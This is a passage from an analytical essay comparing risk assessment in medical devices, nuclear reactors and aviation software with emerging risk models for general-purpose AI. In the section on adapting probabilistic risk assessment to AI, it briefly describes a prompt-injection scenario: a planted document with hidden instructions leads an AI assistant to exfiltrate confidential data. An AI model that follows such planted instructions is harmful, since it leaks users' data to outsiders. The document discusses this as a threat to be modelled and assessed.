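*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious health problems or death. Only 19% of the devices had gone through the FDA's most demanding review, while 71% had come through the equivalence route. Many devices that could seriously harm or kill people had therefore received the lighter review, much as MCAS avoided a detailed analysis because of how Boeing classified it. The equivalence route also handles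 far more devices, so these figures do not show that its devices fail more often.

Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For instance, a matrix might divide probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into "low" and "high" at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 would then count as medium because its probability is high. A risk with a probability of 0.38 and a severity of 0.37 would count as low, although its expected harm is about twice as great (0.14 against 0.065).

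Cox showed that such errors are worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A risk matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. This pattern is common in medicine and probably applies to AI risks too. His results are mathematical and do not measure how often manufacturers make bad decisions with matrices. ISO 14971 does not require a matrix, and under its guidance manufacturers should justify any they use.

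*Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), by Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber, tested whether different teams reach the same results. Two teams from hospitals in the same British trust applied failure mode and effects analysis to the use of two antibiotics, and only about 17% of the failures appeared on both teams' lists. The study was small and concerned a hospital procedure, so device manufacturers might do better. Still, it suggests that teams can disagree about what could go wrong even before they estimate anything, as the nuclear teams in the Halden study did. A direct test would give several manufacturers the same device and compare their risk management files, but nobody seems to have published one.

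### Should manufacturers set their own criteria?

Critics object most to the manufacturer's power to decide which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer profits from selling the device, and two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same pump and both comply with the standard. European authorities shared this concern, and annexes to the 2012 European edition listed seven points on which the standard fell short of EU law at the time. These included the manufacturer's discretion over acceptability, its freedom to disregard negligible risks, and a policy of reducing risks only as low as "reasonably practicable", which let manufacturers take cost into account.

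ISO replies that a universal level of acceptable risk would be meaningless for such varied devices. A risk of death that would be unacceptable for a thermometer may be well worth taking for a heart implant. ISO also argues that local laws, customs and values are a better basis for deciding what a society will accept.

Manufacturers have less freedom to decide which risks are acceptable than the wording of ISO 14971 suggests. Detailed product standards set limits for many familiar hazards, such as how much electric current may leak from a device. A manufacturer that meets such a limit can presume that the risk is acceptable unless there is evidence to the contrary, and one that exceeds it would struggle to persuade a notified body that the risk is acceptable. Other devices on the market are also a benchmark.

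This defence works well for established devices but is much weaker for a new kind of device, which may have no product standard and nothing similar to compare it with. The manufacturer then has more discretion even though it has less data. General-purpose AI is mostly in that position. ISO's argument from the variety of devices is also weaker for AI, because a handful of companies sell broadly similar models, and a regulator could set common criteria for them more easily than for thermometers and heart implants. Weighing risks against benefits is also harder to justify, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, whereas a patient who accepts the risk of an implant usually gets the benefit.

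## Software and machine learning in reactors, aircraft and medical devices

Engineers can count how often pumps and valves wear out or break. Software doesn't wear out or break, so if a program gives a wrong answer, somebody made a mistake while specifying or writing it, and the mistake was there from the start. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why people still speak of software failure rates. A faulty program fails only on certain inputs, and because these turn up irregularly, its failures look random.

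Critical software therefore has a failure rate in principle, but nobody can measure it before the software goes into use. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medical devices have worked around this for decades. Their treatment of software is the part of these regimes closest to the problem AI providers face.

### How much testing a failure rate takes

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*pT*). A tester who has seen such a run can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. The boundary is where e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, or *pT* ≈ 3, so the running time needed is:

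*T* ≈ 3 / *p*

Applied to the limits for the three most severe classes of aircraft failure, this gives:

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Class with this limit | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

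A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. The test inputs also have to resemble those in service, and the program has to stay the same. If engineers correct a fault, they have a new program, and the correction may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed.

Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for the first failure when testing a program that has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Tests can run faster than real time if the program seldom receives input. For a program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy would be only 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests cannot be sped up this way.

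A reactor's shutdown system is an easier case because it has to act only when something goes wrong. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure. Computers are now fast enough for very long simulations, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the system's responses are correct.

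### What prior evidence can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, so it seems reasonable to count what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do this with the gamma prior that nuclear analysts use for diesel generators. If its first parameter, *a*, is 1, the prior has the same effect as *b* hours of failure-free running. After *T* more hours without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate is:

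3 / (*b* + *T*)

A manufacturer that needs to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but can test for only 10,000 hours, must start with prior belief equivalent to 2,999,990,000 hours of failure-free testing. The test adds almost nothing to what the manufacturer must already believe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000 if there is no prior belief about its reliability.

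The best source for such a prior would be the service record of the same program in the same conditions. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in 30 years, by which time the airlines are about to scrap the aircraft. Even if the software never failed in that time, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still 33 times too high.

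Manufacturers can also cite the past success of their methods. If a method has produced *n* adequate programs in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next program is adequate is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of an inadequate program is still 1 in 22. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the first 20 programs are known to have met a standard that nobody can test.

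Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures that the program had reached by then. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated another program's record to the reliability needed for flight control. Engineers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach it, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

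Redundancy works well for hydraulic pumps but is less effective for programs. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to each of 27 separately written versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

Moderate testing can also miss this dependence. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, while two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for a century would probably see no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, they would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

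Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. One was to demand only as much reliability as people can measure, and the other was to give up on measuring it. British nuclear regulators have leaned towards the first, and aviation authorities took the second.

### Reactors: limits on what software may claim

Modern reactors use software to detect accidents and start the emergency systems, so analysts have to include it in the PSA. The IAEA's SSG-3 says they should consider both a program that fails to act and one that acts when it should not, since an unnecessary command can start an accident. To estimate the probability of either failure, they should consider operating experience, including from other industries, and how the developers wrote and checked the program. But the guide states that "all methods have limitations in producing a justifiable reliability number", and that the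 industry has not yet established a recognised practice.

The uncertain probability of software failure can easily determine a risk model's result. Suppose a protection system has four identical channels, any of which can shut the reactor down, and the hardware of each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the hardware failures are independent, all four channels fail together with a probability of 10⁻¹². But the channels run the same program. If that program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the demand, the whole system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and hardware failures contribute almost nothing to that figure. The IAEA therefore asks analysts to look for shared software errors between systems as well as within them. If the model assumes that operators will step in when the software fails, analysts should also check whether the same failure would blank the operators' instruments.

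Countries disagree about whether and how to quantify the risk of software failure. According to the IAEA, some expect a quantitative estimate, others accept only a qualitative analysis of the design, and some allow numbers but limit how low a failure probability anyone may claim. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini cited a British guideline under which no one could claim a probability below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for safety-critical software. Testing can demonstrate this level. An operator that needs a lower probability has to add a separate safety system and cannot rely on claims that the software was written with unusual care.

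Reliability requirements for whole protection systems have become stricter despite the limit on software. Littlewood and Strigini noted with some dismay that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to achieve 10⁻⁹ failures per demand, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's two decades earlier.

In the United States, the NRC expects designers of digital protection systems to assume that a shared software error disables those systems, and to show that the plant could cope or has a different kind of backup. Since 2023 it has also accepted risk-based arguments about how much backup is necessary. The basic assumption is deterministic, like the assumed break of a cooling pipe, and requires no failure rate for the software.

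### Aircraft: assurance in place of a probability

For software, aircraft manufacturers use development assurance instead of a failure probability. The standard for this is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It defines five levels of rigour:

| Level | Worst failure condition the software could cause | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
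|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and record-keeping. For Levels A to C, developers must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to the code that implements it. This helps them find code that no requirement calls for, which might do something nobody intended, and requirements they forgot to implement.

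The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome on its own. For example, a program might release the thrust reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would satisfy Level B but would not reveal that a programmer had left out the check for being on the ground. Level A requires at least three tests, including one with the lever pulled in the air.

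None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C deliberately does not use one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason for giving no guidance on predicting reliability from the development record: "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In Littlewood and Strigini's reading of an earlier edition, the authorities wanted a very low failure probability but could not get proof of it, so they settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification".

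A manufacturer can lower a component's level by changing the design around it. If a catastrophe would require two independent components to both fail, the industry's development guidelines allow one at Level A and the other at Level C, or both at Level B.

### Medical devices: assume that the software fails

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. National committees voted down a draft second edition in 2021, and work on a replacement followed. The standard requires manufacturers to assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. They then judge how likely that failure is to lead to injury.

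The ventilator from ISO's guidance shows how this works. Suppose its software fails and commands a dangerously high pressure. A mechanical relief valve opens in 999 cases out of 1,000, and if it sticks, 1 patient in 10 suffers a lung injury. With illustrative figures, the probability of harm is:

1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴ per use

The true figure is lower, because the software does not fail every time. But the manufacturer can defend each number in the calculation by testing valves and asking doctors. To improve the result, it would have to install a more reliable valve or a weaker blower, because promising better code would not change the calculation.

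IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes, which determine how much care manufacturers must take over the code. Software is in Class A if its failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk once safeguards outside the software are counted. Otherwise, it is in Class B if the possible injury is not serious, and Class C if the failure could cause serious injury or death. Class B requires a documented architecture and checks of the individual software units, and Class C adds a detailed design. As with aircraft, the effort required depends on the severity of a failure, but manufacturers can reduce that effort by adding an effective safeguard outside the software, such as a relief valve.

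The method depends on safeguards outside the software. A program that examines scans for tumours has no physical safeguard like a relief valve. If it misses a tumour, the only remaining safeguard is a radiologist who also reads the scan, and who may have come to trust the program. When the software's probability of failure is set to 1 and the estimate of the radiologist's reliability is poor, the calculation shows little more than that the device could be dangerous.

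### What development assurance achieves

Aviation's safety record is the best argument for development assurance. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year under software control, and investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to code that failed to meet its requirements. This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it does not show how much DO-178C contributes, because the same companies also employ experienced engineers, reuse proven designs, test heavily and install backups.

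In a 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini found little direct evidence that the recommended practices make success more likely. Engineers who use IEC 61508, a general industrial standard with similar levels, could not agree on what following it shows about a program's reliability. Nobody was recording how often a property that developers had "proved" mathematically later turned out to be false. Comparing fault rates in Level A and Level C software would be an obvious start, but manufacturers have little reason to publish their mistakes.

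The two researchers also argue that careful specification and checking are evidence that a program may have no faults, because they aim to remove every fault. These practices are poor evidence for the more usual claim that a program with faults fails at a particular rate.

This distinction can favour assurance. If a manufacturer is justifiably 99% confident that a program is perfect, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies. A program known to fail at 10⁻⁹ per hour has only about a 91% chance of getting through the fleet's 90 million hours without failing. But if the first program would fail once in 10,000 hours if it were imperfect, its average failure rate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reducing that average to 10⁻⁹ would require 99.999% confidence in perfection, and it is hard to see what could justify that.

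Software can meet its requirements and still cause an accident if the requirements are wrong. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a report for the FAA, reviews accidents in which one component sent bad data and the others responded exactly as designed. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight control computers false spikes in the angle of the nose to the airflow. The computers pitched the aircraft down abruptly, seriously injuring 12 people. They had met their requirements, but those requirements did not include an adequate check on whether the incoming data made sense. Verification under DO-178C compares software with its requirements, so it could not have caught this omission. The requirements for MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also lacked an adequate check on incoming data.

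### Why trained models are harder

DO-178C relies on people being able to read a program and say why each part is there. In machine learning, an algorithm produces the decisive part of the program. Developers choose a structure and supply examples, and the algorithm adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Engineers cannot trace an individual number to a requirement or tell what the model will do by reading the numbers. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE concluded that the existing standards could not be relied on to certify such systems.

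Testing every statement also reveals little about a neural network. The code that runs the network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and nearly all of it runs for any input. Testing with a single photograph of a runway could therefore satisfy the Level C rule without showing how the network handles other photographs.

Requirements are a deeper problem. Engineers use machine learning to recognise runways because they cannot write down what a runway looks like in all weathers. The training examples then serve as part of the specification, so a gap in them is a gap in the requirements, and there may be no document in which a reviewer could notice it.

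The argument from perfection does not carry over to machine learning. A careful reviewer might believe that a short program for a shutdown system has no faults, but an image classifier makes mistakes even in its own tests. Good development practice therefore cannot support the claim that a classifier is free of faults, which is the kind of claim Littlewood and Strigini thought such practice supported best.

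However, testers can count visible mistakes. If a model misreads 1 image in 1,000, a few tens of thousands of images are enough for a good estimate of its error rate. Ordinary critical software fails too rarely for testers to estimate its failure rate this way.

The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the test images match real use. Suppose a model misreads 1 image in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. If fog makes up 1% of the test images, the measured error rate is about 2 in 10,000. At an airport with fog 20% of the time, the same model's error rate would be about 21 in 10,000, roughly ten times higher. Successive images from one approach are also much alike, so a camera that takes ten pictures a second does not provide ten independent tests each second. A research project for the European regulator, with its final report published in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*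 (2024), therefore concentrated on whether the data are representative, whether performance carries over to new data, and how well it withstands disturbances.

### Aviation's draft standard

The joint committee has been working since 2019, and its main standard is ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot on a draft produced about 1,800 comments, according to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

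The draft the committee presented in August 2025 leaves aircraft-level safety assessment unchanged. Manufacturers still carry out the functional hazard assessment and treat the processors and sensors as ordinary hardware that fails at random. The new rules apply to the "machine learning constituent", the model and the data processing it needs. Its developers must meet objectives for the model's data, training and performance, and these objectives become stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

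The committee limited the first edition to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and to models that stay fixed once they are in use. It deferred reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, to a second edition. Human factors and information security are also outside the scope, although subgroups have begun to look at both. General-purpose language models would be excluded for several reasons, including that their developers commonly use reinforcement learning and that people try to trick them.

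Most importantly, machine learning may not be used in any component that requires a level above C. The committee says this cap guards against the uncertainties of a new technology, and the time needed for testing also supports it. A major failure condition has a limit of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which 1,000 simulators could demonstrate in under two weeks if the simulation were realistic. Demonstrating the stricter limits for more severe failures would take years or centuries. The cap need not exclude machine learning from all critical functions, because a designer could in principle pair a Level C model with an independent Level A program that checks its output and can overrule it.

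The committee has not quite settled what it means for a model to pass. In its presentation, it describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, in the tradition of DO-178C, but also says that safety in machine learning amounts to "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model with an accepted error rate is not correct in the DO-178C sense. If the standard accepts error rates, they belong in the fault tree, as a valve's failure rate does, and someone has to justify them.

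### Europe's aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is writing its own rules alongside the industry standard. It groups AI into systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that work with them (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human may be remote or absent. Before drafting any rules, it commissioned studies of neural networks. The second study (EASA, 2021) covered how to include such networks in a system's safety assessment.

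The agency bases its approach on a "W-shaped" development process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests, and the W adds a second V. Developers first collect data, train the model and check what it has learned. They then put the trained model into the aircraft's software and hardware and check it again, because a model that performs well on a developer's machine may behave differently once compressed to fit a smaller computer.

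EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a new issue of its technical guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3. This exploratory guidance is therefore already broader than the industry standard, though neither is yet a settled way to certify a trained model.

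### Guidance for medical devices and reactors

Medicine has far more practical experience with machine learning. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use it, most of them for reading medical images. In 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body, published TIR34971, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO's own companion document followed in June 2026. Both are guidance and do not replace the ISO 14971 process.

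TIR34971 mainly adds hazards for manufacturers to look for. The training data may be wrong, incomplete or unlike the patients who will use the device. A model may pick up a feature that correlates with a disease in one hospital but not in another. Users may trust the model too much, which weakens the human safeguard that diagnostic software often depends on. For a skin cancer detector trained mostly on light skin, the hazardous situation would be a false all-clear for a patient with darker skin. A manufacturer can measure how often this happens if it has enough images of such patients, but the hazard arose because the training data had too few of them.

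Nuclear regulators have gone less far. In September 2024 the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to start from established safety and security engineering, to consider how much damage a failure could do and how independently the AI acts, and to manage the system throughout its life. The document sets no new requirements and offers no method for including a trained model in a PSA. An analyst who tried to include one would face the difficulties that SSG-3 describes for ordinary software, and could not rely on reading the code.

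### Models that change in service

The draft aviation standard excludes models that keep learning after release, because they would no longer be the models the authority approved. For medical devices, the FDA can authorise some changes in advance. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it needs fresh approval for anything outside the plan.

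The agency thus approves a procedure for making and testing changes, rather than each new model. This suits a technology that improves every few months, but it makes the tests in the plan decisive. Every retrained model is a new program, so its predecessor's failure-free hours count only as prior evidence, whose value depends on how similar the two models are. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between programs. Similarity is even harder to judge between two versions of a trained model, which may differ in every parameter.

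## Risk models built so far for general-purpose AI

AI providers will find very few finished risk models to copy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most published estimates measure what an AI model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Published scenarios tend to cover one kind of risk and seldom follow it through to the harm. Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" only for work that combines scenarios with estimates, a stricter definition than the Code's, under which a description of pathways is enough. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation that builds such models, so they have an interest in the standard they propose.

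The two most complete attempts are a procedure based on probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) for assessing any AI system, and SaferAI's nine quantified models, which cover only cyberattacks.

### A PSA for AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PSA into a spreadsheet that guides assessors from a list of hazards to a report card. Assessors cannot search a trained model piece by piece, as they would a reactor, so the paper divides the system into "aspects". These are the system's capabilities, such as planning; its knowledge of risky subjects, such as biology; and its affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act. A fourth category lists what could be harmed, from individuals to ecosystems.

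For each aspect, assessors imagine that it has reached the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harm from success as well as from failure, since a system that plans well but misjudges side effects may carry out a dangerous plan competently. This should help with cases like MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which worked as specified. In more thorough versions, assessors also look for pairs of aspects that are dangerous only in combination.

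The most detailed level of the hazard list contains only examples, and assessors have to add their own. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The assessors then trace pathways forward from an aspect to a harm and backward from a harm to its causes, with event trees and fault trees among the suggested tools. In one example, someone plants a document with hidden instructions in the files that an AI assistant searches. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. A separate list describes how harms spread through society. For instance, in the AI counterpart of a common cause failure, many hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and the same groups of patients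 get worse care at all of them.

#### Bands and risk levels

Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities spurious for events that have never happened, so assessors choose bands. There are six for severity and nine for likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten. A matrix converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

| Probability during the period assessed | Severe (700+ deaths) | Devastating (40,000+) | Extreme (3.5 million+) | Globally catastrophic (500 million+) |
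|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, a flaw that Cox found in risk matrices generally. It assigns level 7 to a 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths), but level 6 to a 1 in 2,000 chance of 10 million deaths (5,000 expected deaths). The likelihood scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

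The report card shows the highest level that any scenario reached. This prevents a grave risk from being averaged away, but it also makes fifty scenarios at level 6 look no worse than one. In a PSA, by contrast, analysts add up the frequencies of all the cutsets. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team records the highest well-justified estimate, whereas the IAEA generally prefers best estimates.

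#### The product formula

To estimate the likelihood of a scenario, assessors break it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, purely for illustration, that testers are 90% sure a model has a dangerous capability. The chance that somebody misuses it within a year is between 1% and 20%, and the chance that misuse leads to the harm is between 5% and 30%. The two ends of the result are:

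- 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,200
- 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 5.4 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 19

The high end is 120 times the low end. For a "devastating" harm, the risk level would be anywhere from 5 to 7. The whole range comes from the second and third factors, which have the least data. Providers put most of their effort into the first factor, but even complete certainty that the capability exists would raise the result by only 11%.

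The second factor also depends on how many people have the opportunity to misuse the model. If 50 groups each had an independent 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%, twice the top of the assumed range. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for the number of opportunities and for dependence between steps, but the formula doesn't show how.

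Specialists from other high-risk industries reviewed drafts of the procedure and liked how it breaks down scenarios and records uncertainty. Their approval is some evidence that the procedure is sensible, but not that it gives consistent results. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that its risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible, and leave tests of consistency between assessors to future studies.

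### From benchmark scores to damage

In SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from the risk without AI and then estimate how much AI adds. For an attack, they multiply together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They intend the method for all four risks that the Code requires providers to consider, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

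A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, links the risk model to AI capabilities. The researchers tell experts the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model can solve and ask how each factor would change if attackers had that model. Once the experts have answered for several levels of difficulty, a provider could use a new model's score to look up the estimates. This would make the risk model quick to update, which matters when AI models improve every few months. However, the method assumes that the benchmark measures the capabilities attackers need.

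#### The pilot study

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) first tried this on one step of an attack, the creation of malicious software by a criminal group. It used five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of these tasks and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

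The study followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts estimated individually, saw and discussed one another's answers, and then revised their own. The discussion is meant to let experts clear up misunderstandings and share evidence without having to agree. The experts had 15 minutes for each task.

The organisers gave the experts a starting point of 25%, which was professional forecasters' estimate of the group's chance of success without AI. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the organisers excluded two experts' responses because they had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. Some of the apparent precision may also come from the common starting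 point, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen.

#### Nine models of cyberattacks

The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. It uses a public catalogue of attackers' tactics to divide each attack into steps, such as getting in, moving through the network and doing the damage. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The researchers considered more detailed attack trees, the security counterpart of fault trees, but rejected them because data on specific networks are sparse and the experts would have had too many numbers to estimate.

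The best-documented scenario concerns gangs that lock the data of small companies and demand a ransom. Without AI, the researchers estimate ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.064 and costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this result against other information. It implied a plausible income for each gang member, and scaling the ransoms up to all such criminals gave about $600 million a year, not far from one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is useful but rough because it relies on further guesses about how many criminals there are.

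The underlying data are much worse than those for diesel generators. One security company put the average ransom in 2024 at $2.73 million, while another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025. The two companies surveyed different kinds of victims. Neither attackers nor victims have much reason to publish failed attacks, so analysts can count some successful attacks but not the total number of attempts. A nuclear analyst would have the same problem if operators reported only the generators that failed to start.

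#### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only the ransomware scenario for small companies, because that scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.

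For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'.

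Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts' estimates also had flaws. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Still, the comparison gives little support for relying on simulated experts in the other eight scenarios, where no human panel made estimates. The method is also circular in one respect. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score to represent the best AI available, so the model was estimating how dangerous AI at its own level would be.

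#### Simulation and results

The researchers connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that feed into it. The benchmark scores feed into the attack steps, the number of attackers and the damage. To calculate the risk, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times.

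Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert is a good precaution, because an expert who overestimates attackers at one step may also do so at others. Mixing experts within a draw would make these errors appear to cancel out. Using one draw for two generators that share their failure data serves the same purpose.

However, the mean of the pooled draws equals the ordinary average of the experts' means, so a few very high estimates can dominate it, as one expert's estimate did for large pipe breaks. In the human experts' results, the mean was above the range containing the middle half of the draws.

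For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates gave these expected losses per year:

| AI available to the attackers | Low end (5%) | Most likely | High end (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high end is about 200 times the low end. AI may have made a difference even though the most likely value in that row nearly equals the $102 million without AI. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, whereas the most likely value is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher mean. The range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, so a single bad year could be worse. A regulator would learn more from a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's.

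The best AI models of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. The simulated experts attributed the decreases partly to unreliable AI tools, which could hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that part of the reported decrease was also an artefact of the distribution they used for quantities, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest estimates of the number of attackers without AI are 10, 20 and 200, which gives a mean of 48. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract a few more attackers might answer 12, 22 and 40. The most likely value rises, but the mean falls to 23 because the expert gave a narrower range.

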